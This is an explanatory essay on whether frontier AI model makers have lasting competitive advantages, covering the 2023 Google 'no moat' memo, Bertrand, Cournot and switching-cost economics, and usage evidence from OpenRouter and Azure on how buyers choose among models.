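# Switching between AI models: why frontier models may lack lasting competitive advantages

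## What AI companies sell and why their models are said to have no moat

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output in response to requests. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its maker sets by running the program over enormous quantities of data, a process called training. A few companies train the strongest models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and they replace their main models every few months. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of ability available at the time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

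Economists, investors and the companies themselves disagree about whether anyone can profit for long from selling frontier models. Sceptics usually say the models have no *moat*, meaning an advantage that lets a company keep customers and charge above cost for years despite rivals' efforts. A moat can come from economies of scale, patents, high entry costs or a well-known brand (Daniel, 2023, *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*). The investor Warren Buffett, who made the word common in business, told investors in 1999 to care less about how fast an industry would grow than about how durable one company's advantage in it was.

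### What customers buy

The most familiar product is a subscription to an assistant, a chat program such as ChatGPT or Claude. Customers pay a flat monthly fee to use the assistant up to some limit. Anthropic offers Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans to individuals, and Team and Enterprise plans to organisations. IntuitionLabs (2025), in a price guide updated in December 2026, lists Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 and Ultra at $200.

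Other companies' software uses a model through an *API* (application programming interface). The customer's program sends a request over the internet, naming the model and including whatever the model needs to read. The seller's computers run the model and return the result. Sellers measure and bill for this use in *tokens*, which are units of text. By the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

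Sellers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output tokens cost several times more. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10 and $0.50, an eightieth of those prices. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on an earlier model, Opus 5, that uses 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million (25 cents) and 15,000 output tokens at $25 per million (37.5 cents). A charge of 8 cents for the hour's running time brings the total to 70.5 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens repeat material that Anthropic's system has already stored, the total drops to 52.5 cents.

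Some customers buy AI models through a reseller and never deal with the maker. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports from the company's filing to sell shares to the public that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud businesses rent out computing power, also resell Anthropic's models. All of the revenue in the filing, according to Rijo, comes from metered use and subscriptions, and none from advertising.

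AI companies also sell products built on their models. The leading example is the coding agent, a model running inside a program that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands and checking the results, over many steps and with little supervision. Anthropic's agent is Claude Code. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, says it works in the programmer's terminal, in code editors and in cloud sessions, either alongside the programmer or on tasks the programmer has handed over. OpenAI has built its own agent, Codex, into ChatGPT. Companies can charge for these products by subscription, by token or both, so the bill does not always show whether the customer is paying for the model or for the software around it.

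ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, whereas in early 2026 Anthropic still earned most of its money through the API, according to Narayanan and Kapur's August 2026 essay *Up the Stack*.

### Who sells, and how open-weight models fit in

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the established sellers of frontier models. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of his newsletter on the industry, adds Meta, the owner of Facebook, which joined them in October 2026 with a model called Muse Wonder. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter Big Technology, estimates that there may be five to seven leading laboratories, counting Google, Meta and SpaceX, none of which needs a quick profit from AI, and Chinese competitors.

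Much of that Chinese competition takes the form of open-weight models. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, so any company with the hardware can run it. Makers of closed models such as Claude share the weights only with chosen resellers. Once a maker publishes the weights, it cannot stop others from selling access to the same model, and those sellers have no development costs to recover. DeepSeek and MiniMax, both Chinese, publish models this way. Meta releases both open and closed models. Patience reports that three days after releasing Muse Wonder, the company published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open.

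Open-weight models, even weaker ones, matter to frontier companies because they give customers a cheaper alternative. In the spring of 2026, MiniMax's M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo use these prices to argue that open-weight models limit what frontier companies can charge. Patience similarly argues that such models can set the price without winning much of the market.

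### What a model costs its maker

*Development cost* is all spending on the research, experiments and training that lead to a model, including salaries, data and failed attempts as well as the final training run. The company pays it before selling any tokens, and the amount is the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

*Inference* is running a finished model to answer requests. Every request occupies expensive chips and uses electricity, so the cost of inference rises with use. A subscriber who uses the model all day may cost the company more than their flat fee.

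An AI company's *gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which is mainly inference. If a company sells $10 worth of tokens and spends $4 producing them, its gross margin is 60%. The remaining $6 has to pay for development, offices, sales staff and everything else, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money overall.

### The Google memo of 2023

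The phrase "no moat" entered the AI debate through a document headed "We Have No Moat", which Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, published inside the company in early April 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis received the document from an anonymous member of a public chat server and published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023).

Sernau was writing a few weeks after the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant for researchers, leaked to the public. He thought Google and OpenAI were watching each other while "a third faction", the open-source community, overtook both. He based his argument on low-rank adaptation, a technique that improves a model by leaving its billions of parameters unchanged and training a much smaller set of corrections to them. This took less than a day and cost about $100. People could share and combine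 the corrections, so hobbyists' improvements accumulated, while a company that trained a giant new model from scratch lost its earlier improvements. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

He argued that Google's models were still slightly better but the gap was closing fast, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. Secrecy would not help, since Google's researchers regularly left for rivals and took what they knew with them. He saw Meta as the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its design for free. He advised Google to publish the weights of some smaller models and let others build on them, as it had done with its Chrome browser and Android phone software.

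Patel and Ahmad noted when they published the memo that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said a couple of months later that he believed the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions.

### The claim in 2026

People still use the phrase "no moat", but they no longer rely on much of Sernau's reasoning. The 2026 version of the argument largely leaves out hobbyists with laptops. It holds that each frontier company is threatened mainly by the other frontier companies, and also by open-weight models from well-funded firms. Narayanan and Kapur name Gary Marcus, Ed Zitron and Cory Doctorow among the writers who have made the argument persistently since the memo.

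The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that leaving Facebook means leaving one's friends, but a call to a model sends tokens out and gets tokens back, and changing supplier is "a configuration change". They see model companies as squeezed between customers who can leave at once and chip suppliers who face little competition. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, asks whether models have just become a commodity, a good that buyers treat as the same whoever makes it, and recalls a debate in early 2025 over whether AI laboratories would become like airlines, with high costs, thin margins and little to tell them apart.

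Put together, these versions come to an argument with four premises.

1. *Leading models are close substitutes.* For most work a customer would be about as well served by one company's best model as by another's. If so, demand for any one model should have a high *price elasticity*, the percentage change in quantity bought when the price rises by one percent: a small increase would send many buyers elsewhere.

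2. *Changing model is cheap.* The *switching cost* is everything a customer gives up or spends in moving to a rival, beyond the rival's price. It can include rewriting software, testing the new model, teaching staff new habits and losing stored conversations. *Lock-in* is the state of a customer whose switching cost is high enough to stop a move that would otherwise pay. Those who hold this premise say that few customers are in that state. Many already practise *multi-homing*, using or paying for several competing services at once, and developers can use a *router*, a service or program that sends requests to any of many models through one interface. If the premise is right, a low *retention rate* (the share of a group of customers still paying after a stated time) should follow whenever a rival has a better offer.

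3. *Any lead is short.* When one company does release a clearly better model, rivals match it within months. *Model life*, the time for which a model is its maker's main product before a successor or rival displaces it, is short for the same reason.

4. *So a model's earnings stop before they have covered its development cost.* The maker cannot charge much above cost while rivals are level with it, and the period in which it stands ahead of them is too brief to make up the difference.

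The conclusion is that no model gives its maker a lasting advantage, and that the money spent on developing it may never come back.

The argument that AI models have no moat requires both that the models be close substitutes and that customers can switch between them easily. If models were identical but switching took a year's work, most customers would stay where they were. If switching were free but one model stayed far ahead for years, its maker could charge a great deal for it. When both conditions hold, the argument can draw on economic theory, which explains precisely why sellers of identical goods end up charging little more than cost.

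Whether a short-lived model recovers its development cost also depends on how much it earns before a rival displaces it. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and brings in $500 million a month from token sales at a gross margin of 60%. It earns a gross profit of $300 million a month, so it needs ten months to recover its development cost. If a rival displaces it after six months, it has earned back $1.8 billion and falls $1.2 billion short. With twice the sales at the same margin, it would earn $3.6 billion in those six months, which more than covers the cost.

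### A model's advantage and a company's

All four premises are about models, but investors buy shares in companies. A company can have a lasting advantage even if none of the models it releases does.

Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that individual models lack a lasting advantage but argues that the companies that make them can still have one. By the time rivals have matched a leading model, he argues, its maker has released the next one, and the customers who pay extra for the best model move to that. On this view, the company's advantage is its ability to keep producing leading models, using its researchers, its computing power and what it learned from the last model, even though no single model leads for long. Some of the spending on one model may also contribute to the next, which makes it harder to say what any single model cost.

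AI companies can also profit from the products they build on their models. Narayanan and Kapur accept that models are largely undifferentiated and switching costs low, and conclude that selling inference alone will not repay the investment. But they think this problem is limited to the inference business. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code are harder to replace than the models inside them, and the companies are quickly moving towards such products. They cite the precedent of IBM, which turned to services as computer hardware became a commodity and eventually sold its personal-computer division to Lenovo. Big Technology suggests that a company with a narrow lead might go further and stop selling its best model through the API, keeping it for its own products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he does not want to do that.

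A company might also recover the cost of each model without ever having profits it can keep. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that AI laboratories can report profits, but worry that a laboratory must put every dollar into the next training run to stay ahead, and that rivals catch up as soon as it stops. They cite EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize for the work in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent the scanner's earnings on trying to keep its lead.

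## What economics says about prices when products are close substitutes

The standard model of sellers with identical products dates to 1883, when the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand reviewed a book by Augustin Cournot. Cournot had assumed that rival sellers each choose how much to produce and then accept the market price, and he found that a few sellers could keep prices well above cost. Bertrand objected that sellers choose prices, and that each will try to undercut the others. Narayanan and Kapur, among others, apply Bertrand's model to AI.

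### Two sellers and one price

Suppose two companies sell access to models that buyers regard as identical. Producing another million tokens costs each company $2, and each has enough chips to serve the whole market. Buyers can see both prices and switch to the cheaper seller at no cost.

Suppose two companies sell interchangeable AI models that cost $2 per million tokens to run, and both charge $6. Each has half the customers and earns $4 per million tokens. If one drops its price to $5.90, it wins all the customers and earns $3.90 on twice as many tokens. The other now sells nothing, so it cuts its price to $5.80. At any price above $2, a company gains by going slightly below its rival, so the cuts stop only at $2. At that price, a company that charges more loses all its customers, and one that charges less loses money on every token. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation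 in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

In the Bertrand model, two sellers are enough to push the price down to marginal cost, and adding more doesn't lower it further. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because real markets with two sellers seldom behave this way. Development cost doesn't affect the price, because each company has already spent that money and can't recover it by keeping its price up if customers have gone to the rival.

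The result depends on every condition in the example, including that the sellers behave as if they will compete only once. Companies that watch each other's prices every day may realise that a price cut brings only a day or two of extra sales before the rival matches it, so both could stay at $6 without discussing it.

### A better model or a cheaper one

Now suppose one company's model is better, by an amount that buyers value at $3 per million tokens. The rival can't charge less than $2 without losing money. Buyers do better with the stronger model at any price under $5, so its maker can charge just under $5 and take the whole market. It can't charge more, even to a buyer for whom the work is worth $50, because that buyer could use the weaker model for $2. Once the rival catches up, the price falls back to $2.

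A cost advantage works similarly but is less profitable. If the models are equally good and one company can produce a million tokens for $1.20, it can charge just under $2 and keep almost 80 cents. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) applies this reasoning to a proposed marketplace in which providers compete for each task at a guaranteed quality. Users may pay less than under today's fixed token prices if the qualified providers have similar costs, and more if the cheapest provider's costs are far below the next one's. Some of this competition is not visible in today's price lists, because the cost of serving a model and the quality of its answers vary by task while the price per token stays the same.

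### Switching costs

Suppose two models of equal quality each cost $2 per million tokens to run, and switching sellers costs a customer the equivalent of $1 per million tokens. The rival can charge as little as $2, but switching brings the customer's total cost to $3, so the current seller can charge up to $3 and keep its customers. A rival whose model is worth $3 more to customers could still win them, but only by charging less than $4, because the current seller could cut its price to $2.

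The $1 is a one-time switching cost averaged over the tokens a customer then buys. For example, a business that buys 100 million tokens a month might need $1,200 of an engineer's time to test another model and move to it, which is $1 per million tokens over a year. The average rises to $2 if the business expects to move again after six months. For a business that buys a hundred times as many tokens and needs the same engineering work, it is one cent over a year.

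Economists have also asked whether sellers gain from switching costs overall, given that they have to win the customers first. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a long survey of the subject, starts from a model with two periods. In the second period, the seller that already has the customer charges cost plus the switching cost, which is $3 in the example, and makes a $1 profit. Both sellers expect this, so in the first period each will give up as much as $1 to win the customer, and the price falls to $1. Over the two periods the customer pays $4, which is twice the cost, as if switching were free. Economists call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

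The profits rarely cancel out exactly. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, notes that most theoretical models agree with the popular view that switching costs raise profits. Customers who expect a price rise later are less attracted by a low price now, so sellers gain less by cutting prices. A seller that loses the first round also has a chance to win some of the winner's less attached customers later. If that chance is worth 40 cents per million tokens, winning now is worth only 60 cents more than losing. The first price then falls only to $1.40, and both sellers end up 40 cents ahead. Klemperer adds that there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though the few laboratory experiments also point to higher profits.

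AI companies largely charge old and new customers the same published token prices. When a company has to do this and has many locked-in customers, it gains more by charging a high price than by cutting it to attract new customers. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. It helps newcomers win buyers who have not yet chosen a supplier, so large market shares tend to shrink.

Switching costs can be high even when switching takes no technical work. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1999 study by Shum, which found that households behaved as if changing their brand of breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. They caution that such studies do not account for consumers thinking about future prices. They also distinguish the one-time cost of learning a new product from costs that recur with every switch, such as returning rented equipment. A programmer who has learned both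 Claude Code and Codex can switch between them without having to learn either again.

Some AI subscriptions look like the bargain stage of this pattern. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026), a heavy user of Anthropic's $200 Claude Code plan can use $600 to $1,500 of computing a month at API prices. Those prices include a markup, so Anthropic loses less on such a user than the gap suggests, and lighter users may make up for it. But a company that does sell below cost to win customers needs them to stay when it raises the price, and without switching costs it can't recover the early discount.

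### The markup rule

In these examples every buyer leaves at the same price. In practice some leave after a small increase and others put up with a large one, so a seller has to weigh the customers it would lose against the extra money it would get from those who stay.

Suppose a seller raises its price by 1%. It gains 1% of the price on each unit it still sells. If its price elasticity is 4, it also loses 4% of its sales, and on each lost sale it gives up its margin, the difference between the price and the cost of one more unit. The most profitable price is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal, which gives the rule

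(price − cost) / price = 1 / price elasticity

With an elasticity of 4, the margin is a quarter of the price, so a model that costs $2 to run should sell for about $2.67. At an elasticity of 2 the price would be $4, and at 10 it would be $2.22. If models are identical and switching is free, the elasticity is infinite and the margin is zero.

The elasticity in the rule is the one a single company faces. Demand for one company's model may respond strongly to price even when demand for AI as a whole hardly does, because buyers can switch to a rival. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) finds that consumers are highly price sensitive.

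The rule also gives an estimate of elasticity from a company's margin. If a company with a 60% gross margin is charging its most profitable price, its elasticity is about 1.7, which means its customers are not very willing to leave. That estimate is too high if the company is holding its price down to win customers, and it is also unreliable if the company has run out of chips.

### When sellers run short of chips

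In Bertrand's model, each seller can serve every customer who wants to buy from it. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) drops this assumption. In its model, two sellers of an identical product first choose how much capacity to build, then see each other's choice, and then set prices.

Suppose that nobody buys tokens at $20 per million, and that each $1 cut in the price adds a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion) to yearly demand. The capacity to produce a million tokens a year costs $2, and using it costs nothing more. Their formula for the price is (a + 2b) / 3, where *a* is the price at which demand disappears and *b* is the cost of capacity. The price here is $8, even though both sellers compete on price and customers can switch freely.

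Each seller builds enough capacity for 6 quadrillion tokens and takes in $48 billion. Cutting the price wouldn't increase its sales, because it already sells everything it can produce. Raising the price to $9 would reduce demand for its tokens to 5 quadrillion and its revenue to $45 billion. Building capacity for a seventh quadrillion would lower the price to $7 and the seller's profit from $36 billion to $35 billion.

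AI companies commit to chips and data centres well before they sell the tokens, so the model's timing fits them reasonably well. It implies that prices can stay above cost while chips are scarce, even if the AI models are identical. But if each seller has built enough capacity to serve the whole market, Bertrand's result applies again, and the price falls to the cost of running chips they have already paid for, which might be 50 cents in electricity and upkeep out of the original $2.

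Kreps and Scheinkman built their model to show that the outcome depends on what sellers decide and in what order, not to describe any important market accurately. They wrote that whether Bertrand or Cournot was right depends on the details of each market.

### Why only a few firms may fit

Better models usually come from spending more on development. Shaked and Sutton's *Natural Oligopolies* (1983) studies markets where products differ in quality and every buyer would choose the same one at equal prices. It proves that if the cost of producing one more unit rises only slowly with quality, there is a fixed limit to the number of firms that can sell distinct products above cost. The limit depends on buyers' tastes and incomes. Once a market reaches it, neither market growth nor lower development costs make room for another firm.

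This happens because competition between the best products pushes their prices down. Suppose one of the leading models now sells for $3 per million tokens, and even the least demanding buyer would pay $1.50 more for it than for a third company's model. The third company would have to charge less than $1.50 to sell anything, but its model costs $2 to run.

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose their quality, and then set prices. Two firms enter and choose different qualities, which softens the price competition between them, and both make a profit.

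The limit may not apply to the whole AI market. It holds only if running costs rise slowly with quality, and Anthropic's token prices differ by a factor of 80 between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Prices aren't costs, but a gap that wide suggests that stronger models are much more expensive to run. If every model were sold at cost, someone sorting emails would pick a small model and someone writing complicated software a large one, which leaves room for more firms. There is also room for more firms if buyers disagree about which model is best, for example if programmers prefer one company's model and lawyers another's. The limit is more plausible among frontier models of similar size.

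### Who pays for the next model

The argument that AI models have no lasting competitive advantage has a weak point. If the price of tokens fell to the cost of inference and stayed there, no company could pay for its next model from sales. Some would stop developing frontier models. The rest would face less competition and could raise prices until their margins covered their development costs.

The capacity example can show how this might work if the buyers and the $2 cost stay the same and each company also spends $10 billion a year on development. Cournot's method gives the price and profit for any number of sellers.

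| Sellers | Price per million tokens | Gross profit of each | After development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8.00 | $36.0 billion | $26.0 billion |
| 3 | $6.50 | $20.3 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 4 | $5.60 | $13.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 5 | $5.00 | $9.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 6 | $4.57 | $6.6 billion | −$3.4 billion |

With six companies in the market, all of them lose money. Two leave, and the remaining four make a modest profit. If development cost $20 billion a year, only three could stay, and buyers would pay $6.50.

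The outcome is more extreme when sellers have ample capacity. Two sellers of identical models would each charge $2 and lose their whole $10 billion, so one would eventually give up. The other could then charge as much as $11, the most profitable price for a single seller facing these buyers. A new rival would probably stay out, because entering would cost $10 billion and push the price back down to $2. Fiercer price competition can therefore leave fewer companies that can afford to compete. Open-weight models would limit how far the last seller could raise its price, since buyers would pay extra only for the difference in quality.

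Shaked and Sutton (1983) point out that if entering a market has even a small fixed cost, firms that sell at the cost of producing one more unit cannot survive in it. Low switching costs should therefore lead to thin margins or few firms, but they can't keep every company at a loss forever.

This reasoning overlooks companies that don't need their models to pay for themselves. Google and Meta can fund theirs from advertising, and some publishers of open-weight models release them for reasons other than token sales. Companies like these could hold prices down for years while rivals that depend on selling models run out of money. A company can also respond to losses by spending less on development, which slows progress without reducing the number of firms. And even if a surviving company covers its costs from now on, that does not repay the people who funded the earlier losses, some of them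 in companies that have closed.

Firms may be taken over instead of closing. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns in Brookings' *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that unless regulators act first, dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash like those that hit the railways.

Slight evidence suggests that buyers already pay something towards development. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that a 1% higher training cost goes with a 0.43% higher token price, so a model that cost twice as much to train sells for about 35% more. Under pure Bertrand competition, training costs would not affect prices. But the estimate comes from only 18 observations, and models that cost more to train also tend to be better and more expensive to run, which would raise their prices anyway.

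### Furman's argument that users get the gains

In a February 2026 New York Times essay, the Harvard economist Jason Furman argued that competition of this kind is already under way. Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* quotes him as saying that easy switching has forced AI companies to pass the gains from innovation on to users. In a contestable market, the threat of losing customers to a competitor keeps prices down even if there are few sellers. One of Furman's main examples is the $20 monthly subscription, which OpenAI introduced and many rivals matched. Its price had not changed in three years, while the products improved greatly. The other is the price of performance equivalent to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which had fallen about 70% a year, from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to 40 cents. The Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies.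 I couldn’t have been more wrong*, a short summary of the essay, adds that he regards the companies' profits as uncertain.

Falling prices alone don't prove competition, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall, though by less. In the example above, if cost dropped from $2 to $1, a single seller would cut its price from $11 to $10.50, while two identical sellers would cut theirs from $2 to $1. A fall of 98% is hard to explain without rivals, but it was in the price of a level of ability that is no longer near the frontier. Buyers still pay a lot for the best model, and the price drops once others can match it, as the example of the $3 quality lead would suggest.

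The unchanged $20 price is harder to interpret. Companies may be competing by putting more into the subscription, until $20 buys close to $20 worth of computing. But companies that want to avoid a price war might also settle on one price and keep it. Some prices changed in the months after the essay. PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that Google had cut its cheapest plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month and its most expensive from $250 to $200, and that OpenAI was considering large cuts. It attributed the shift to slower subscriber growth and more careful spending by businesses. Meta, which had always given its AI away, was testing its first paid plans. Anthropic's Pro plan still cost $20 in December.

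In a September interview reported in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), Furman said it was far from certain that AI would become a winner-take-most market like search or social networking. He also suggested that fewer and fewer buyers will need the best model. He compared frontier models to cars whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters only to racing drivers.

A company with a quality lead could earn less if fewer buyers are willing to pay a lot more for the newest model. Suppose several rivals sell an older model at its cost of $2 per million tokens, and the leader's newest model costs the same to run. Buyers with a fifth of all demand would pay up to $3 more per million tokens for the newest model, and the rest would pay up to 50 cents more. For every 100 million tokens that buyers want, the leader can earn about $60 by charging just under $5 and selling only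 to the first group, or about $50 by charging just under $2.50 and selling to everyone. If the first group shrinks to a tenth of demand, the high price earns only about $30, so the leader does better to charge the lower price. It then earns about $50 instead of $60, while the model costs just as much to develop.

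## How interchangeable leading models are

Bertrand's result assumes that buyers regard two products as identical. No two AI models are identical. People who call them interchangeable may mean that they score about the same on benchmarks (standard sets of questions and tasks used to compare models), that they do a particular buyer's work equally well, or that buyers actually switch models when a price or a model's quality changes. Prices come under pressure only if buyers switch, and equal benchmark scores don't guarantee that they will.

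Models with equal scores can have quite different abilities. If two models each answer 70 of 100 test questions correctly, one may miss mostly chemistry questions and the other mostly contract law questions, so a law firm would prefer the first. A difference in scores can also matter less than it seems to. A shop that uses a model scoring 70 to sort its email into five folders may get the same results from one that scores 40. A company may also keep paying for the more expensive of two equally suitable models because nobody there has compared them.

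In spring 2025, users of two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, sent more tokens to Claude 3.7 Sonnet than to Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025). Yet Gemini was cheaper, at $1.25 per million input tokens against Claude's $3, and scored higher on the Aider polyglot coding benchmark, with 72.9% against 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning. Fradkin wonders whether Claude had better "vibes" for coding, whether the apps worked better with it, or whether users preferred the brand. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a few weeks old, and Google had limited how much developers could use its first version, so slow adoption may explain some of the gap.

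### What benchmark scores leave out

Blind comparisons can separate how much people like a model's answers from the effects of brand, price and the trouble of switching. On the website LMArena, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two random models, and votes for one before learning their names. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used the votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what people value in an answer.

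Users mostly value ability, and models with high benchmark scores tend to win their votes. But users also differ in taste, chiefly in how readable, long, assertive or heavily formatted they like answers to be, and these qualities vary between companies' models. Models with high scores on coding tests did better with voters who asked about code or mathematics and worse with voters who wanted help with writing or a casual conversation. Caoui estimates that greater intelligence accounts for 61% of the average user's gain from new models between July 2024 and July 2025, and for 71% in coding. Tone, readability and formatting account for the rest. After OpenAI released GPT-5, it brought back the less capable GPT-4o because users missed its style.

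A vote on one answer is weak evidence of whether a coding agent will finish a two-hour job. A popular tone or format also may not give a company an advantage for long, because a rival could train its next model to write the same way.

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the best closed models' most impressive gains over open-weight ones. That is an impression from using the models, and the benchmarks can't confirm it because it concerns gains they don't measure. Buyers' spending offers another way to check.

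### The evidence from OpenRouter and Azure

The most detailed evidence on buyers comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), by four economists, two of them at Microsoft. Most of its data come from OpenRouter, the largest router, which offers hundreds of models and charges a fee of about 5%. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes every day. The economists collected these figures from its website and the Internet Archive, and studied usage from January 2025, when the daily record becomes complete.

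The economists' other source was Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which provided individual firms' daily usage from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure then offered few popular models apart from OpenAI's, so these data are more useful for studying how firms divide their use among models than how they choose between makers. Most firms sent nearly all their use to one model. To measure ability, the economists used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks. The index covers only half of OpenRouter's models, but those models handle 87% of OpenRouter's tokens.

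They had no experiment to draw on, so they compared the prices of models with equal scores, recorded which model led in each kind of work, tracked what happened to existing models in the 20 days after a rival's release, and estimated how usage responds to price. They say the ideal experiment would have given a new model to some randomly chosen users and withheld it from others.

Across 152 models, open-weight ones cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score. Even so, open-weight models had only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December, so buyers don't seem to choose on price and score alone. The paper's introduction describes the share as "consistently below 30%", which the August figure contradicts. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the scores may miss abilities buyers care about, or that buyers may value open-weight models less because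 of weaker brands, worse support or privacy concerns.

Closed models also seldom changed price. Weighted by usage, they did so in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Companies can still compete while prices are stable by releasing better models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 4 Sonnet, an improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at nearly the same price.

### Different models for different work

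Economists call products vertically differentiated when everyone agrees which is better, and horizontally differentiated when buyers prefer different ones even at equal prices. Horizontal differences matter more for a company whose model is not currently the best, because they let it keep some customers.

OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests into twelve kinds of work, and no model led in all of them. In late 2025 Google's models led in just over half, while Anthropic's had led in programming until xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok Code Fast 1. Customers also used models of different ability for different work. On the Artificial Analysis index, where the top score was then a little over 0.7, the average model used for programming scored 0.51 and the average model used for translation 0.32. Customers doing search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results)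 paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with 17 cents for translation. Most tokens went to models well below the best available.

Within each kind of work, usage was concentrated on a few models. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Translation scored close to 8,000, and programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. OpenRouter as a whole scored much lower. Demand for open-weight models is also concentrated. Among the popular families compared in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), two from DeepSeek received 57% of the requests.

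Demirer and colleagues take the variety of leaders as a sign that models have different strengths. This is convincing for programming, since programmers choose strong models and will pay for them. It is less clear for translation, where nearly everybody uses one model at 17 cents. That could also fit Bertrand's model of price competition, in which everyone buys from the cheapest seller. Translators may find many models good enough and pick the best bargain.

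### Whose customers a new model takes

When a company releases a strong model, the models that lose users are presumably its closest substitutes. Fradkin first looked for substitutes this way in April 2025, using three months of OpenRouter data and three releases. His larger study with co-authors covered six releases on OpenRouter and two on Azure.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by almost as many tokens as the new model gained, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The release of Claude 4 Sonnet had a similar effect on Claude 3.7, although many customers kept using the older model. By contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, grew quickly without visibly reducing use of rival models. So did Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI subsidised and Roo Code offered free. It gained a huge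 share within a week of its release in August 2025, while use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its earlier trend.

Fradkin and his co-authors conclude that Sonnet models compete mainly with one another, and that Anthropic's customers see its models as different from other companies' models. But moving from one Sonnet to the next is about the easiest switch a customer can make, because the supplier and the price stay the same. The method can also miss a loss of market share when the market is growing quickly. If total use doubles while a model's own use stays level, the model loses half its share, but a chart of its tokens stays flat. Something like this may have happened when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, since use of Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's V3 stopped growing as use of the new model rose.

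Usage clearly shifts between model makers over several months. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter tokens reached 50% in early 2025, but by the middle of the year Google had overtaken it with just over 40%. A 20-day window is too short to capture customers who take months to decide.

It is also odd that the old models kept so many users, since switching models on OpenRouter takes almost no work. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of a workshop where Fradkin presented the results, gives three possible reasons. Testing a new model may take more work than it seems, developers may have built their software around the old one, or the models may differ, and usage figures look the same in all three cases.

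### What an elasticity between hosts can show

A direct way to find out whether buyers will switch models is to change a price and see how usage responds. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, instead compares price and usage across models and finds almost no relationship, with a 10% lower price going with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The study interprets this as a sign that companies with closed models can charge what they like for important work. But better models tend to have both higher prices and more users, which can hide the users that a high price drives away. Taken literally, the result means a price elasticity of about 0.06, at which any seller could raise its price and take in more money while serving fewer tokens. Sellers would already have done this if they could, so the figure can't describe the demand that any one company faces.

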